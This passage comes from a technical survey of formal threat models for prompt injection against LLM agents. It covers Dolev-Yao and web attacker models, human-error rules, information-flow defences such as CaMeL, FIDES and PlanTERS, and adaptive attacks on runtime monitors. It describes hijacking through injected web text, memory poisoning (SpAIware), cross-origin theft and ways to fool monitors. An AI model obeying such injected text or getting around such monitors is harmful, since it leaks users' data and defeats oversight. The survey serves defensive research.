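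The repair for WebAuth also supports modelling weaker attackers. The application server stores a random number in the browser's cookie at the start, the login server copies it into the token, and the application server checks at the end that the two match. Alloy found no attack on the repaired version within its size limit, but a network attacker can still defeat it by overwriting the cookie. An analyst who accepted only defences that stop network attackers would have to reject this repair, even though it stops attackers who only have a website.

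Akhawe and colleagues found the flaw by checking a goal they call session integrity, which requires that an attacker can't cause an honest server to take a sensitive action. They record what caused each request, such as a link, a form or a redirect, and check whether the attacker is in the chain of causes. For Alice, this check would need to separate an email to her landlord, caused by her own request, from an email to Mallory, caused by Mallory's page. But a tool call comes from a language model that has read everything in its context. If all of that counts as a cause, the check can't separate the two emails, because once the assistant has read Mallory's page, Mallory is in the chain for both.

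### What an origin confines

Browsers can keep track of causes because they attach an origin to every page, made up of the page's scheme (such as HTTPS), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read data belonging to another. Even a hostile script on Mallory's page can't read the bank page in Alice's next tab.

Text in a model's context has no comparable boundary, because the model reads the bank's page and Mallory's as one sequence. Site Isolation is one of Chrome's basic barriers between sites, and Google warns that a compromised agent with unrestricted access to websites can create "effectively a Site Isolation bypass".

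Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents early that year. Four of the agents read frames embedded from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. On Atlas, a malicious page could steal the contents of an embedded frame, and a malicious frame could steal from the page around it. The other three of these agents met the preconditions for the attack, but the researchers found no working injection for them and weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. They conclude that where an agent can cross origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

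In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often browser agents leak private data from one page to another. In their main test, a user has the agent do something on a page with private data, such as a bank's, and then do an unrelated task on a second page that contains an instruction to write the private data there. When they removed the instruction, the leaks stopped, so the hostile text was causing them.

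Their results also allow a rough comparison of web and gadget attackers. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, handwritten injections succeeded in 81 to 100 percent of runs on a form that the attacker owned, depending on the type of private data. On Reddit, where the attacker could only post, they succeeded in 3 to 42 percent. Owning the page seems to help a lot, although a form is also a natural place for an agent to enter data. But with the same model in VisualWebArena, an older research system, injections on GitHub pages mostly did better than the form.

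The 2010 model restricts what kinds of content a gadget attacker can post, because in a browser the kind determines what the content can do. Plain text can't act in a browser, so sites let it through and filter out scripts, which can. As Iqbal points out, an injected instruction is plain text, so it passes the filter, and an agent that follows it acts with the user's authority. Mallory can therefore attack through a site that lets strangers post nothing but plain text.

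The 2010 model also rules out the step that causes the harm. Akhawe and colleagues assume that users may visit the attacker's site but never mistake it for an honest one, and type secrets only into the site they mean to use. Without some such limit, they note, a user "could simply send his or her password to the attacker", and most web defences would fail. They exclude phishing for this reason, though they allow that others could relax the assumption. Alice's assistant does something very similar to sending the attacker a password. The web attacker therefore describes well how Mallory's text reaches the assistant, but the model needs an extra rule for what happens afterwards, as the Dolev-Yao model does.

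Software outside the model can restore some of the missing boundary. Wang and colleagues built a system that labels data with its origin, carries those labels over to anything the agent writes, and asks the user before sending data to a different origin. The system eliminated violations in their tests and increased running time by about 2 to 6 percent.

But an origin only roughly indicates who wrote something. A comment on a shop's page has the shop's origin, so if it persuades the agent to buy the wrong item from the same shop, a check for data crossing origins won't detect the attack. Third-party code causes a similar problem. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers attribute 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site itself. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a compromised advertising script that shares its host site's origin and can therefore register malicious tools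 for visiting agents.

### Scripts inside a Dolev-Yao model

Dolev and Yao's methods can also be used with the web attacker. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2014), in *An Expressive Model for the Web Infrastructure*, built a detailed model of the web on top of a Dolev-Yao model of messages. The only difference between their two attackers is that a web attacker can receive and send messages only at his own addresses, while a network attacker can listen at and send from any address. Fett and colleagues used the model to find serious flaws in BrowserID, Mozilla's login system, including one that let an attacker log in as any Gmail or Yahoo user.

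Their model also contains scripts, so someone could plausibly extend it to agents. The browser gives a script some input $x$, and the script returns a command, such as following a link. To cover every malicious script at once, they define an attacker script that may return anything in $d(x)$, the set of messages derivable from $x$. On Mallory's page, the browser includes in $x$ only what his origin may access. This excludes Alice's account number $s$, so $s \notin d(x)$.

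One could model an agent by treating Mallory's text as an attacker script and giving it a larger input $c$, the agent's whole context and everything its tools can look up. Then $s \in d(c)$, so the script can return a command to email $s$ to Mallory. Mallory is still a web attacker with the same website. The leak comes from replacing $x$ with $c$, which is a change to the software that reads his page.

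Proofs in the extended model would be long and manual, because Fett and colleagues gave up automatic checking in exchange for accuracy. The model would also overstate the danger, as the obedience rule does, because an attacker script does everything it can.

Fett and colleagues accept a similar limit for ordinary websites. Their model leaves out the details of programming languages, so it can't determine whether a server is vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets his own script onto an honest site. They can, however, have the server send out the attacker script when it receives certain malicious input, and study the consequences. An agent that obeys Mallory could be modeled the same way, but this wouldn't predict which of his sentences the agent will obey.

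## The case for keeping the network model and changing the recipient

The Dolev-Yao model and the web models both need an extra rule for what Alice's assistant does with Mallory's text. On another view, they need this rule because they wrongly assume that the recipient, if honest, can't be persuaded to stop following the protocol. Mallory can persuade the assistant to do that. On this view, the 1983 definition of the attacker doesn't need to change.

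People can also be persuaded to deviate from a protocol, and security researchers have studied this for longer. Ellison introduced the idea of a security ceremony, a protocol analysed together with its human users. It includes steps that protocol designers usually leave out, such as reading a screen, talking to someone or carrying a card through a gate. In *X-Men*, Sempreboni and Viganò object that the standard tools divide the world into attackers and processes that follow the specification, which leaves out people who make mistakes. Alice's assistant also seems to fit neither category, since it isn't working for Mallory but sends him the account number anyway.

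### Fallible humans as rules

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, kept Tamarin's standard Dolev-Yao attacker and changed how the human participants are modeled. They count any departure from the protocol as a human error, whatever the reason. An infallible human follows the protocol like any other honest participant. An untrained human doesn't know the protocol and may do anything the model allows, including blindly following the attacker's instructions.

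They write this behaviour as rewriting rules. The fact $HK(H, \langle t, x\rangle)$ means that the human $H$ knows the value $x$ under the label $t$, such as "password". An untrained human can make up a new value and remember it, accept and remember any value that arrives, and send any remembered value to anyone. On an insecure channel, the sending rule is

$$HK(H, \langle t, x\rangle) \;\longrightarrow\; Out(\langle H, P, \langle t, x\rangle\rangle),$$

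where $P$ is any recipient and $Out$ puts the message on the network. It follows that no protocol can keep secret anything an untrained human knows, because the attacker can just ask for it.

A trained human can do all of this except break certain rules. (The word comes from a talk, Radomirovic's *Human Errors in Security Protocols* (2016); the paper's own term is "rule-based".) Basin and colleagues define four kinds of rule:

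- NoTell: never send information of a given kind to anyone.
- NoTellExcept: send it only to one designated recipient, over a channel the attacker can't read.
- NoGet: reject any message that contains information of a given kind, such as a link to a software update.
- ICompare: compare incoming information of a given kind with what one knew at the start, and ignore the message if they differ.

Tamarin enforces a rule by discarding every run in which the human breaks it, so a trained human never misapplies a rule. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the psychological research that inspired them. They also describe a "skilled" human, who knows the whole protocol but may slip a fixed number of times, but they don't develop that version.

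### Logging in on an infected computer

One of the case studies, MP-Auth, is a protocol for logging in to a server, such as a bank's, from a computer that an attacker may control. The user also has a phone that the attacker doesn't control and that already holds the server's public key.

1. The user types the bank's name on the computer, which contacts the bank.
2. The bank sends its identity and a fresh random number through the computer to the phone.
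3. The phone displays the bank's identity. The user checks it and types the password on the phone.
4. The phone encrypts the password so that only the bank can read it, and sends it back through the computer.

Tamarin proves that if the user is infallible, the bank accepts a login only when the user took part in it. For an untrained user, it finds an attack. The user types the password on the computer, although the protocol never asks for that, and the attacker can then log in without the user. Adding a single NoTellExcept rule, that the user enters the password only into the phone, restores the proof. The user needn't know anything else about the protocol.

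Payments are harder to secure. The user types a payment on the computer, the bank sends the details to the phone, and the user presses OK. An untrained user presses OK without reading the details and confirms a payment that the attacker entered. None of the four kinds of rule prevents this, because the user would need a rule about one particular step. Basin and colleagues therefore had the phone display a random code beside the details and required the user to type the code to confirm. Untrained users still copy the code without checking the payment, but the new version is secure for anyone who follows the ICompare rule.

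They compared six login protocols in this way, always assuming that the attacker controls the computer. Most of the protocols had no step for confirming a transaction, so they added one where they could. The table shows the least reliable user for whom each guarantee holds.

| Protocol | The user took part in the login | The user sent the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Untrained | Trained to compare |
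| Google 2-Step | Untrained | Trained to compare |
| One-time password by text message | Untrained | Trained to compare |
| MP-Auth | Trained to guard the password | Infallible |
| MP-Auth with a code | Trained to guard the password | Trained to compare |
| Phoolproof | Nobody | Untrained |
| Sound-Proof | Nobody | Nobody |

The first three protocols tolerate untrained users at login because someone has to copy a fresh code from the phone each time. Phoolproof and Sound-Proof prove only that the phone took part. But only Phoolproof protects transactions for untrained users, who type the transaction directly into the phone for it to sign.

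Phoolproof guarantees only that the user sent the transaction the bank received. If Mallory persuades an untrained user to type in a payment to him, the guarantee still holds, because the user sent the payment. With agents, the same kind of guarantee would hold for the email to Mallory, because it does come from Alice's assistant.

### Adjusting the attacker and generating mistakes

Some work on ceremonies changes the attacker too. It describes a Dolev-Yao attacker as the most powerful one possible in a ceremony, but argues that giving him full power on every channel is unrealistic when people take part. If two people compare a code face to face, for instance, an attacker can't plausibly intercept one person's words and substitute others. It proposes an adaptive threat model instead, in which the analyst sets the attacker's powers for each ceremony.

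This would make Alice's case more realistic without changing its outcome, since Mallory needs only his website and his mailbox.

Sempreboni and Viganò's tool, also called X-Men, takes a ceremony and generates versions in which the human makes a mistake by skipping an action, replacing one message with another or adding an action. The other participants often have no reply to the mistake, so the tool also changes their roles to match. Tamarin then searches each version for attacks. Some of these attacks may be artefacts of the changes, so someone has to check them against the real system.

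Their main example is London's Oyster card, which passengers touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. A passenger who touches in with one card and out with another may pay the maximum fare for two incomplete journeys, even though nobody attacked the system and every reader worked as designed.

The assistant's email to Mallory fits the description of an added action, and the mail service needs no matching change because it accepts emails anyway. X-Men's mistakes are independent of any attacker, whereas Mallory chooses the assistant's mistake to suit himself. This makes no difference to a search through all the mutations, provided that they include the one Mallory chooses.

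Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann go further in *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* by checking combinations of human threats. They order the combinations of four threat models by strength and find which ones a system's security properties hold against. Applied to agents, this method might show how much misbehaviour a design can tolerate, which is more useful than a single verdict of secure or insecure.

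### Work on language-model agents

The closest published application of this approach to language-model agents is by Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*. They used Tamarin with a Dolev-Yao attacker to analyze four protocols that let agents buy things for users. Their modeled agent may choose the wrong service, alter parameters or repeat requests, as long as the protocol accepts its messages. They don't model why it does so, but mention prompt injection and reasoning errors as possible causes. The agent is similar to an untrained human, although they don't model a trained version. They found 40 previously undocumented cases in which the protocols allow inconsistent results, such as charging twice for one request.

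*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) adds a mutation that puts steps in the wrong order, then applies X-Men to a reception kiosk with a language-model chatbot. But it mutates only the visitor and assumes that the kiosk works normally. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) adapts earlier work on ceremonies to agents that need human approval, but it treats the agent as the adversary, not as a fallible participant. Zheng and Zhang include prompt injection among the attacker's powers, and Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model follows instructions.

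No published study appears to have applied the trained and untrained rules to the agent itself, so the two versions of Alice's assistant that follow are an inference from the research on people.

### Two versions of Alice's assistant

Suppose first that the assistant is untrained. It knows the account number $s$ under the label $\mathsf{acct}$, and the sending rule lets it email anything it knows to anyone, including Mallory, who holds the key $k_M$:

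$$HK(A, \langle \mathsf{acct}, s\rangle) \;\Longrightarrow\; \{s\}_{k_M} \in K \;\Longrightarrow\; s \in K.$$

Under the obedience rule, the assistant needed an instruction before it would send anything. An untrained assistant may send $s$ at any time, without any involvement from Mallory's page, so the model can't show that the page caused the leak. An untrained assistant is also hard to distinguish from a corrupt one, since Mallory can learn whatever it knows and have it pass on whatever he writes.

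In return, any guarantee that holds for an untrained assistant doesn't depend on how the assistant reacts to text. As under the obedience rule, $s$ stays secret if the assistant never receives it or can write only to Alice. One can also prove that a bank pays only the people Alice names, if the bank requires a signature from a phone that the assistant can't operate and on which Alice types the payment herself.

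Changing the recipient lets the network model also cover attacks that contain no instructions. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested shopping agents with product listings that made a false claim about stock or about how two products were related, but gave no instructions. The claim moved agents from the cheaper item to a more expensive one. A rule that the agent obeys the instructions it reads would miss this attack. The model includes the bad purchase because an untrained agent may buy either item for any reason.

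Now suppose the assistant is trained never to send $s$ to a new address. Let $N$ be the set of addresses that Alice approved before the task. The assistant may still do anything an untrained one can, except that

$$A \text{ sends } s \text{ to } P \;\Longrightarrow\; P \in N,$$

and it must use a channel that Mallory can't read. This is NoTellExcept with a list of recipients instead of one. If Mallory isn't in $N$, every message in which the assistant sends $s$ goes to someone else, encrypted. He can then learn $s$ only if Alice or another approved recipient gives it to him. If none of them does, $s$ stays out of $K$ whatever he writes on his page.

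This version also handles the landlord, because Alice can put his address in $N$ so that sending him the account number no longer counts as a leak. But the proof holds only if the landlord keeps the number to himself, and Basin and colleagues treat everyone except the one person under study as untrained. The rule also protects only $s$, so Mallory can still get the assistant to send him Alice's calendar or delete her email.

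A rule about sending $s$ can rely on its label because the assistant had the account number, correctly labelled, before it read the page. Training the assistant to reject instructions from web pages would be a NoGet rule, which depends on the label of the incoming message. The attacker writes that message and can choose its labels, and Mallory wouldn't label his sentence as an instruction.

### Whether training can supply the rule

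The proof for the trained assistant assumes that the assistant follows the rule in every run. A single violation is enough to reveal $s$ permanently, so a trained assistant that breaks the rule once keeps $s$ secret no better than an untrained one. Training can make a language model follow a rule more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will.

Louck and colleagues' results show that models are far from a common standard of resistance to injected instructions. In one test, a product listing contained an instruction for the agent to fetch another user's payment details. Across eight models, with 20 attempts each, the attack's success rate ranged from 100 percent for Mistral Large 3 to zero for GLM-5.2. The zero doesn't show that GLM-5.2 never complies, since the 95 percent confidence interval goes up to 16.1 percent. False claims about products succeeded in 23.3 to 73.3 percent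 of attempts on 17 Google models, and in 1.2 percent on Claude Opus 5. So training evidently can help a great deal, but Louck and colleagues point out that a buyer can't specify or verify this resistance, and that neither price nor vendor predicts it.

The designers of AP2, the payment protocol under test, drew the same conclusion. AP2's security document states that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers". They therefore treated LLMs and agents as what the 2016 model calls untrained participants.

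Two further assumptions could fail even if the assistant always kept its rule. One is that it can recognise an approved address. Jiang and colleagues found that AP2's software checks a merchant against the user's list of allowed payees by identifier, but compares only the name and website if an identifier is missing, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. An assistant that sends $s$ only to "the landlord" has the same weakness if it recognises him by the name on an email.

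The other assumption is about what the participant can do with a secret. The humans in Basin and colleagues' model can join and split values, but can't encrypt anything without a computer. A language model can spell out an account number in words, reverse it or encode it in a web address. A rule that only checks whether $s$ is one of the parts of a message would allow all of these, so the rule has to cover anything the assistant computes from $s$.

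A runtime monitor outside the assistant could enforce the rule, as in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), where a monitor approves or refuses each request the agent makes. The proof would then depend on the monitor, so the assistant would not need to be trained to follow the rule. But the monitor would also have to recognise the account number after the assistant had rewritten it.

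## The case for tracking information flow instead of messages

Another view assumes that Mallory controls the language model once Alice's assistant has read his page. Anything the assistant does next may be his choice, so what its actions can reveal or change matters more than how easily he can persuade it. Researchers who take this view use information flow, the study of which outputs of a system can depend on which inputs, to limit the damage a hijacked model can do.

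Tracking where data came from also helps when the assistant rewrites the account number before sending it. The system doesn't have to recognise the number, because it treats everything the model writes after seeing the number as possibly containing it.

### Noninterference

The classic security goal in this field is noninterference, under which nothing an observer sees may depend on a secret. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the observer is an attacker who also supplies some of the text the agent reads. Write $Act(r)$ for the text he supplies in a run $r$ of the agent, and $Obs(r)$ for what he sees. Any two runs that differ only in their secrets and in his text must then satisfy

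$$Act(r_1) = Act(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; Obs(r_1) = Obs(r_2).$$

So if Mallory's page stays the same, he must see the same thing whether Alice's account number is 1234 or 9875. An assistant that emails him the number fails this test. So does one that visits his website only when the number is even, because he then learns whether it is even, although no message contains that fact and the Dolev-Yao rules don't let him derive it.

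But noninterference also rules out useful assistants. In an example from Dongol called Meeting Reply, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Mallory asks for one and receives the calendar. What he sees depends on Alice's private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even though Alice authorised the disclosure. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also rejected noninterference as too restrictive when they designed a defence called FIDES. They argue that enforcing it would essentially stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had used one that might read confidential data.

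The usual remedy is declassification, in which a policy lists what the system may release. But someone has to write that policy for every task, and the policy doesn't distinguish what the task releases from what an injection adds. Counting an agent as insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction doesn't work either, because obeying may reveal nothing extra. If Mallory's email tells the assistant to send him the calendar and it does, he learns only what he could have learned by asking for a meeting.

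### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS ("Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security"), compares the agent with a reference version that can't be injected. It applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A model then carries out the steps that need one, such as summarising an email. The runtime monitor controls tool calls and every attempt to read untrusted content. The reference version has the same plan and monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

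Say that an agent leaks the pair of secrets $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ if it has two runs, one with each secret, in which the attacker supplies the same text but sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the reference leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

where the reference runs start with the same memory and receive the same trusted inputs. In other words, an injection must not let the attacker tell apart any two secrets that he couldn't already tell apart through the task itself. Nobody has to write a release policy, because the plan serves as one.

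Meeting Reply passes because the attacker may supply different text to the reference agent. Mallory's injected instruction gets him the calendar, but he could also get it from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request. In a variant, Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injected instruction is to include that code in the reply. The agent in Reset Code fails because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

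Dongol points out that the same freedom can make an agent count as secure even when it leaks an entire secret. Suppose the plan lets Mallory guess a secret and tells him whether he is right. He can tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the reference leaks every pair. An injection that sends him the entire secret adds no new pair, so the agent counts as secure, although Mallory now learns the whole secret instead of testing one guess. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it fixes the text given to the reference before the secrets are known.

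### What the attacker sees and controls

Each verdict in PlanTERS depends on three axes: what the attacker observes, how he controls the model, and what an injection can do.

Attackers differ in what they can observe. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach him, and a step-level attacker also sees their timing. A third kind may also see which requests the monitor refuses or which pages the agent reads. These differences can decide whether a system counts as secure. Suppose Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, and the approval covers one message. An injection tries to send a secret instead. The monitor allows this only if the secret is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An event-level attacker learns nothing, but a step-level attacker learns whether the secret matched the reply.

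Event-level verdicts also miss leaks through the number of messages. The definition compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages between consecutive reads in both. If the agent sends him two messages for one secret and only one message for another, he can tell the secrets apart, but the definition never compares those runs.

The attacker controls the model by choosing a parser, which finds tool calls in retrieved text, and an oracle, which determines when the model obeys that text. The attacker therefore never has to search for a phrasing that works. The call's arguments can be any function of the agent's memory, including a rewritten account number. The main restriction is that the oracle's schedule is fixed in advance, so whether the model obeys can't depend on the value of a secret or on whether the monitor has already refused something.

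An injection may cause a single extra call or run a whole program. In designs where a separate model reads the untrusted text, the injection can corrupt only that model's answer.

### The Leaky and Fenced Summarisers

The Leaky Summariser is close to Alice's case, except that the number leaves through a web request instead of an email:

1. The agent looks up Alice's account number, $s$.
2. It reads an email from Mallory with an instruction to fetch an address on his website with the account number attached.
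3. The next step in the plan is to summarise the email, but the oracle makes the model obey at this point. The agent requests a fetch containing $s$.
4. The monitor allows the request because the agent is entitled to use the fetch tool, and Mallory's server receives $s$.

We can prove that this agent is insecure by comparing two runs with the same email but different account numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Mallory receives $s_1$ in one run and $s_2$ in the other. With the reference agent, which never fetches anything, Mallory can't tell the two numbers apart.

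The Fenced Summariser has the same gullible model but a different monitor. When the agent reads the email in step 2, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool. The model still makes its request in step 3, but the monitor blocks it, so Mallory sees nothing. The agent then writes the summary.

The fence theorem extends this to every plan. It holds under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and never gives any of them back.
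- Each injection is a single call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.
- The attacker is event-level and sees no sign of refused requests.
- The run is finite. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not be able to go on obeying forever.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected request, the monitor refuses it and the reference agent waits. When the real agent takes a step of its plan, the reference agent takes the same step. Mallory therefore sees the same messages from both.

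To prevent a leak, the agent has to give up its sending tool before it reads Mallory's email. If it gives up the tool only after reading the email and then the secret, the injection can make it send the secret first. Giving up the tool after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent's memory may hold private data from an earlier session.

An agent that handles a series of emails needs its tools back before each new one. Returning them is safe only if the model starts a new session that keeps nothing from the old emails. SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger described in 2024, violates this condition. A hostile page got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory, which every later conversation loaded. The instruction made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. Dongol shows that the protection works again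 if the monitor treats the stored memory as untrusted text.

A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refuses everything passes. An extra restriction can even make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a secret to Mallory by design, and an injection sends him the same secret through a web request. If the monitor blocks email, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, but the real agent still leaks it through the web request.

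### How much ordinary retrieval this covers

Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, in about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle checked every one. They cover 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker sees refusals. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example. The Meeting Reply verdict, for instance, covers only an injection requesting the calendar.

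PlanTERS excludes hijacking that leaks nothing. If Mallory's page makes the assistant delete Alice's email or pay the wrong person, Mallory may learn nothing new about her data, and the agent can still count as relatively secure. PlanTERS also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, since they have no fixed plan and so no reference agent. Tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, are excluded too, because the attacker could read private data in the query before choosing the reply.

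These exclusions rule out much of ordinary retrieval. Alice's request to summarise one particular page is still covered, because a planner can write out the steps before the assistant reads anything. But if she asks for a good hotel in Lisbon, an assistant will usually search, read the results and use them to decide what to open next. Its model then chooses the calls as it goes, and the search results depend on the query.

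A company database that outsiders can add documents to is a milder case. If the search query depends only on what Alice typed, one could perhaps treat the retrieved passage as text the attacker fixed in advance. But if the query includes her private data, a different secret may retrieve a different passage. The definition compares runs in which the agent reads the same text, so it doesn't cover that case.

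An agent can reveal a secret just by reading a page. In another example, an injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's site, depending on the secret. The agent is secure if the attacker can't see which page it reads, but website owners can see this in their server logs. Mallory therefore sees more than the fence theorem's event-level attacker does. For agents that make no calls and whose plans never read the attacker's pages, Dongol proves that a monitor can close this channel by also blocking reads of those pages once the agent has read something untrusted.

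### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce a policy

CaMeL and FIDES apply similar ideas in working agents. Both use the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this pattern as a separation of duty. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data and can only return values.

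In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model writes a program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with information such as where it came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. In FIDES, the planner still chooses one action at a time, but the software hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or to the quarantined model without seeing its contents. It can also look inside, but FIDES then treats everything the planner does next as untrusted (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

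Each piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts: whether it is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Alice's planner looks at Mallory's page and at her account number, everything it then writes has the label

$$(U, \text{everyone}) \sqcup (T, \{\text{Alice}\}) = (U, \{\text{Alice}\}).$$

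Kolluri and colleagues use a policy for outgoing data that allows an email if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, or if every recipient is allowed to read the contents. The email to Mallory fails both tests. If Alice asks the assistant to send the number to her landlord, the email passes the first test as long as the planner hasn't processed any untrusted data.

The two systems differ most when the right action depends on what a document contains. If Alice asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that someone emailed her, the planner needs the contents of the list. CaMeL's plan can't depend on them. FIDES's planner can read the list, but the user must then approve each consequential action. FIDES can also query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit, though one bit is enough to decide whether a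 payment goes through.

Both systems also track data better than they track decisions. Dongol models a plan in which the quarantined model reads Alice's notes and Mallory's email, and the agent sends Mallory a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes a check of its tags, but an injection can make the choice between them depend on the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this, though PlanTERS doesn't model that mode. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly into what the attacker sees. Costa and colleagues accept that the attacker may still learn a limited amount from which tools the agent calls.

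### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. It stopped every injection when they gave it appropriate policies. Hiding data behind variables wasn't enough to prevent attacks without policy checks.

Such tests count a task as failed if the policy blocks it. Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, argue that this makes the comparison unfair, because many real agents without such a policy ask a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the benchmark and FIDES about 19, with similar completion rates. With no approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24 percent of tasks and FIDES 50 percent. A new version that tells the planner about the policy, so that the planner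 can avoid violating it, completed 59 percent. These figures optimistically assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, even after dozens of approvals.

Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original result on AgentDojo, where it solved 77 percent of tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which solved 84 percent. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on the tool descriptions, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it and so needs to know the output's exact format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that AgentDojo's default descriptions lack this information and that adding it was necessary for reasonable performance.

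Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner can do little without information about what is on the screen. To make FIDES work for these agents, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the planner yes-or-no facts about the screen. The planner could reconstruct everything on the screen from enough of these facts, so the modified system also limits the number of calls.

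### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

Most of these security results come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that defences inside the model had once looked equally strong. Attackers who adapted to twelve of those defences then beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Defences outside the model had faced little independent testing against adaptive attackers.

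One test used an adaptive attack against Progent, a runtime monitor that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary code performs the check, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The attack targeted this model by describing the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, so that the model might permit it.

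The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection in the same suite, and ran the whole study three times.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

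Progent withstood the attack, but this is weak evidence that it would withstand a better one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, so the low figure may partly reflect a poor attack. On office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the model processed the injections but didn't follow them. The study didn't test CaMeL or FIDES. The researchers' company builds security tools based on this type of defence. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

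In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test that included CaMeL. They had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, guided only by how many times each version had succeeded. Across five target models, these attacks succeeded 1.8 to 52.4 percent of the time when there was no defence. They succeeded 0.5 to 7.7 percent of the time against Progent and at most 1.8 percent of the time against CaMeL. All the successes against CaMeL were in travel tasks.

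This made CaMeL less useful. With no attack present, it completed 26 to 53 percent of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63 to 90 percent. Progent's completion rate fell by only about 4 to 11 percentage points on the same tasks, but on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks it fell from 47 to 7 percent with one model and from 37 to 2 percent with another.

The attacker in this test didn't know which defence he faced, so someone who studied CaMeL's policies might do better. But CaMeL checks where text came from, and rewording an injection doesn't change that. The results fit that explanation, and they suggest that lost usefulness is currently a bigger problem for CaMeL than successful attacks.

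### How this differs from the Dolev-Yao model

In both approaches, the attacker is assumed to control one part of the system and the rest is trusted. In Dolev and Yao's model, the attacker controls the network, while the cryptography and the honest participants are trusted. In the information-flow approach, the attacker controls how the language model responds to untrusted text, while the user, the planner, the tools and the monitor are trusted.

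The runtime monitor has therefore taken over the role of the honest participant, since it must follow its rules whatever requests it receives. A monitor is much easier to specify than a language model, but it relies on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues describe how an attacker might trick a user into pasting hostile text into a request, which the system would then label as trusted. They also note that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

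The information-flow approach also assumes secure connections. If Mallory could alter Alice's request on its way to the planner, he could write the plan himself, and the fence theorem would offer no protection. A Dolev-Yao analysis is suited to ruling this out, so a complete argument for an agent's security may need both kinds of analysis.

The approaches also differ in what counts as a leak. The table compares their verdicts on two of Dongol's examples, the assistant that sends its calendar on request and the plan that sends a 1 or a 0 depending on Alice's notes. The Dolev-Yao verdicts follow from defining secrecy as underivability, and Dongol gives the others.

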